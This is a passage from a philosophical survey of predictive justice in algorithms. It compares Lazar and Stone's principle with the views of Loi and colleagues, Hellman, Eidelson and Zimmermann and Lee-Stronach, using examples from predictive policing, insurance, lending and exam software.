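Lazar and Stone could reply that their attention to causes already separates crime records from cameras. Police records partly reflect where officers have been, a fault that evenly placed cameras don't have. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, but police record 60 in the heavily patrolled district and 30 in the other. A model trained on the records would send twice as many patrols to the first district, where officers would then record still more crime. If the city could correct this with surveys of victims, the error is avoidable, and discriminatory policing is an objectionable cause. The crime-record system would then violate the principle, and the violation would be serious.

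That is a good reply about many real systems, but it doesn't fully answer Loi and colleagues, who think the difference would remain even if both systems made the same mistakes equally often. The same segregation would then explain why both send more police to minority districts. The systems would still differ because segregation makes past crime a guide to future crime, but it isn't what makes footage a guide to the crime it shows. Lazar and Stone could count this as an objectionable cause, but they would then be adopting Loi and colleagues' test.

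It is also uncertain how much the adjusted example proves. People know that real police records are often biased, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. The systems also differ in when they send officers. The camera system sends them when somebody has just reported a violent crime, so residents who bear the burden of additional policing at least get a response to a known emergency.

The other possible reply is that the principle states only a necessary condition and was never meant to cover every wrong. This protects the principle from refutation, but it would be more satisfying if the difference lay in the police's decisions or in the results, which Lazar and Stone expect other norms to cover. Loi and colleagues locate the difference partly in the evidence for the predictions, so a complete theory of predictive justice should probably address it.

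### Compounding injustice

Hellman's duty not to compound injustice, introduced earlier, depends partly on a person's reasons. Someone compounds an injustice if she treats it, or its direct effects, as a reason to act and thereby makes the harm worse. In Hellman's clearest example, Amy has been abused by her partner. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that cares only about accuracy will charge Amy more.

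Lazar and Stone's principle gives no reason to object if the insurer's prediction is as accurate as possible for women like Amy. Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge her more, because doing so would add a financial harm to the harm of the abuse. If only one insurer refrained from charging more, it might lose customers to cheaper rivals, so she suggests that a law may have to require all insurers to do the same.

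The two views can also disagree in the other direction. Company X's exam software violates the principle because its makers could easily improve it for dark-skinned students. But a disk failure isn't an injustice, and the company didn't use any earlier injustice as a reason for its actions, so Hellman's duty doesn't seem to apply.

Other reasons can outweigh the duty. Hellman imagines an applicant called Darnell, whose low salary results from racial discrimination. A lender that replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status may still compound the injustice, because discrimination can affect all of these too. But she allows that her duty may change decisions only in borderline cases. The lender in the table might therefore have to accept a victim of discrimination whose risk is 0.52, but not one whose risk is 0.9.

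Eidelson doubts that Hellman's duty exists. He imagines a state that gives prisoners a personality test before deciding whom to release early. Childhood abuse has made one prisoner more prone to violence, so he fails the test. The state is using an effect of the abuse against him, but it would use the same test in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. This reasoning anticipates Loi and colleagues' test, under which the personality test would also be acceptable. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, similarly argues that Hellman's duty gets some of its appeal from a different duty, which he calls the proportionality duty.

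### Patterned inequality

Eidelson's own concern is patterned inequality, his term for inequality that follows lines such as race or sex. He thinks it does more harm than equally large inequality without such a pattern. If employers expect Black applicants to be less qualified, some of those applicants will see less point in gaining qualifications, which seems to confirm the employers' expectation. Poverty also does more damage when a person's neighbours and friends are poor too and can't help her find work.

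Eidelson's verdict differs from the one the principle implies when an employer somehow knows exactly who will do each job best. Her predictions are perfect for every group, so she satisfies the principle. But if most of the best candidates are white men because they have had better opportunities, hiring only the best will continue the pattern. He thinks this is a strong reason not to select on merit alone. In practice the problem is worse, because disadvantaged people who would do well often look less promising in advance.

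Eidelson also disagrees with Lazar about how much history matters. Suppose two countries have the same racial inequality today, but in one it results from centuries of oppression and in the other from a natural disaster. Eidelson sees equally strong reason to reduce it in both. For Lazar and Stone, the second country has no past injustice to remedy, and unless its present arrangements are unjust, the principle might not apply there. This difference may not last long, since on Eidelson's account the inequality would soon produce stereotypes and exclusion there too.

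Because he cares about results, Eidelson doesn't always favour a smaller disparity. If a bank relaxes its rules and many of its new Black borrowers default and lose their homes, the change may make the pattern worse. In the table, 300 of the 500 disadvantaged people the lender refuses would default. So Eidelson might well prefer the existing rule, unless the lender could offer these people loans they were more likely to repay.

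### Treating like cases alike

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, object to how such a lender compares people. In their example, Applicant A is a single mother whose career has suffered because she can't find affordable childcare. Applicants B and C are a couple in a district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway, where banks once refused to lend because of residents' race. Applicant D is just as likely to default, though not because of injustice, so an accurate lender treats all four alike.

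If nobody could predict better for A, B and C, the procedure satisfies Lazar and Stone's principle. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach still consider the procedure unjust. They accept that justice requires treating like cases alike, but they deny that D's case is like the others, because injustice helps explain why A, B and C are poor risks.

Hiding race from the model wouldn't help, since other facts can reveal the same history. Districts where banks once refused to lend now tend to have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter, so even a neighbourhood's average temperature could help predict default. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want lenders to have more information about the effects of injustice.

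Lazar and Stone also criticise doxastic negligence, their term for deciding how to treat someone solely from an algorithm's output. A loan officer can be negligent even if she reaches the right decision from an excellent score. She should ask whether a different interest rate or repayment plan is possible, and whether a refusal would hurt one applicant more than another. If she can't tell how far injustice has affected an applicant, they think she should give that person the benefit of the doubt while she finds out more.

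This could make lending slow and intrusive. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach recognise the loss of privacy, and they answer the worry about delay by arguing that quick decisions are worth little if they entrench injustice. D's objection is harder to answer. If his risk is high because of an illness, he may be as poor as A and no more to blame for it, and he could reasonably ask why she should get better terms. Hellman leaves open whether people also have a reason not to compound misfortune.
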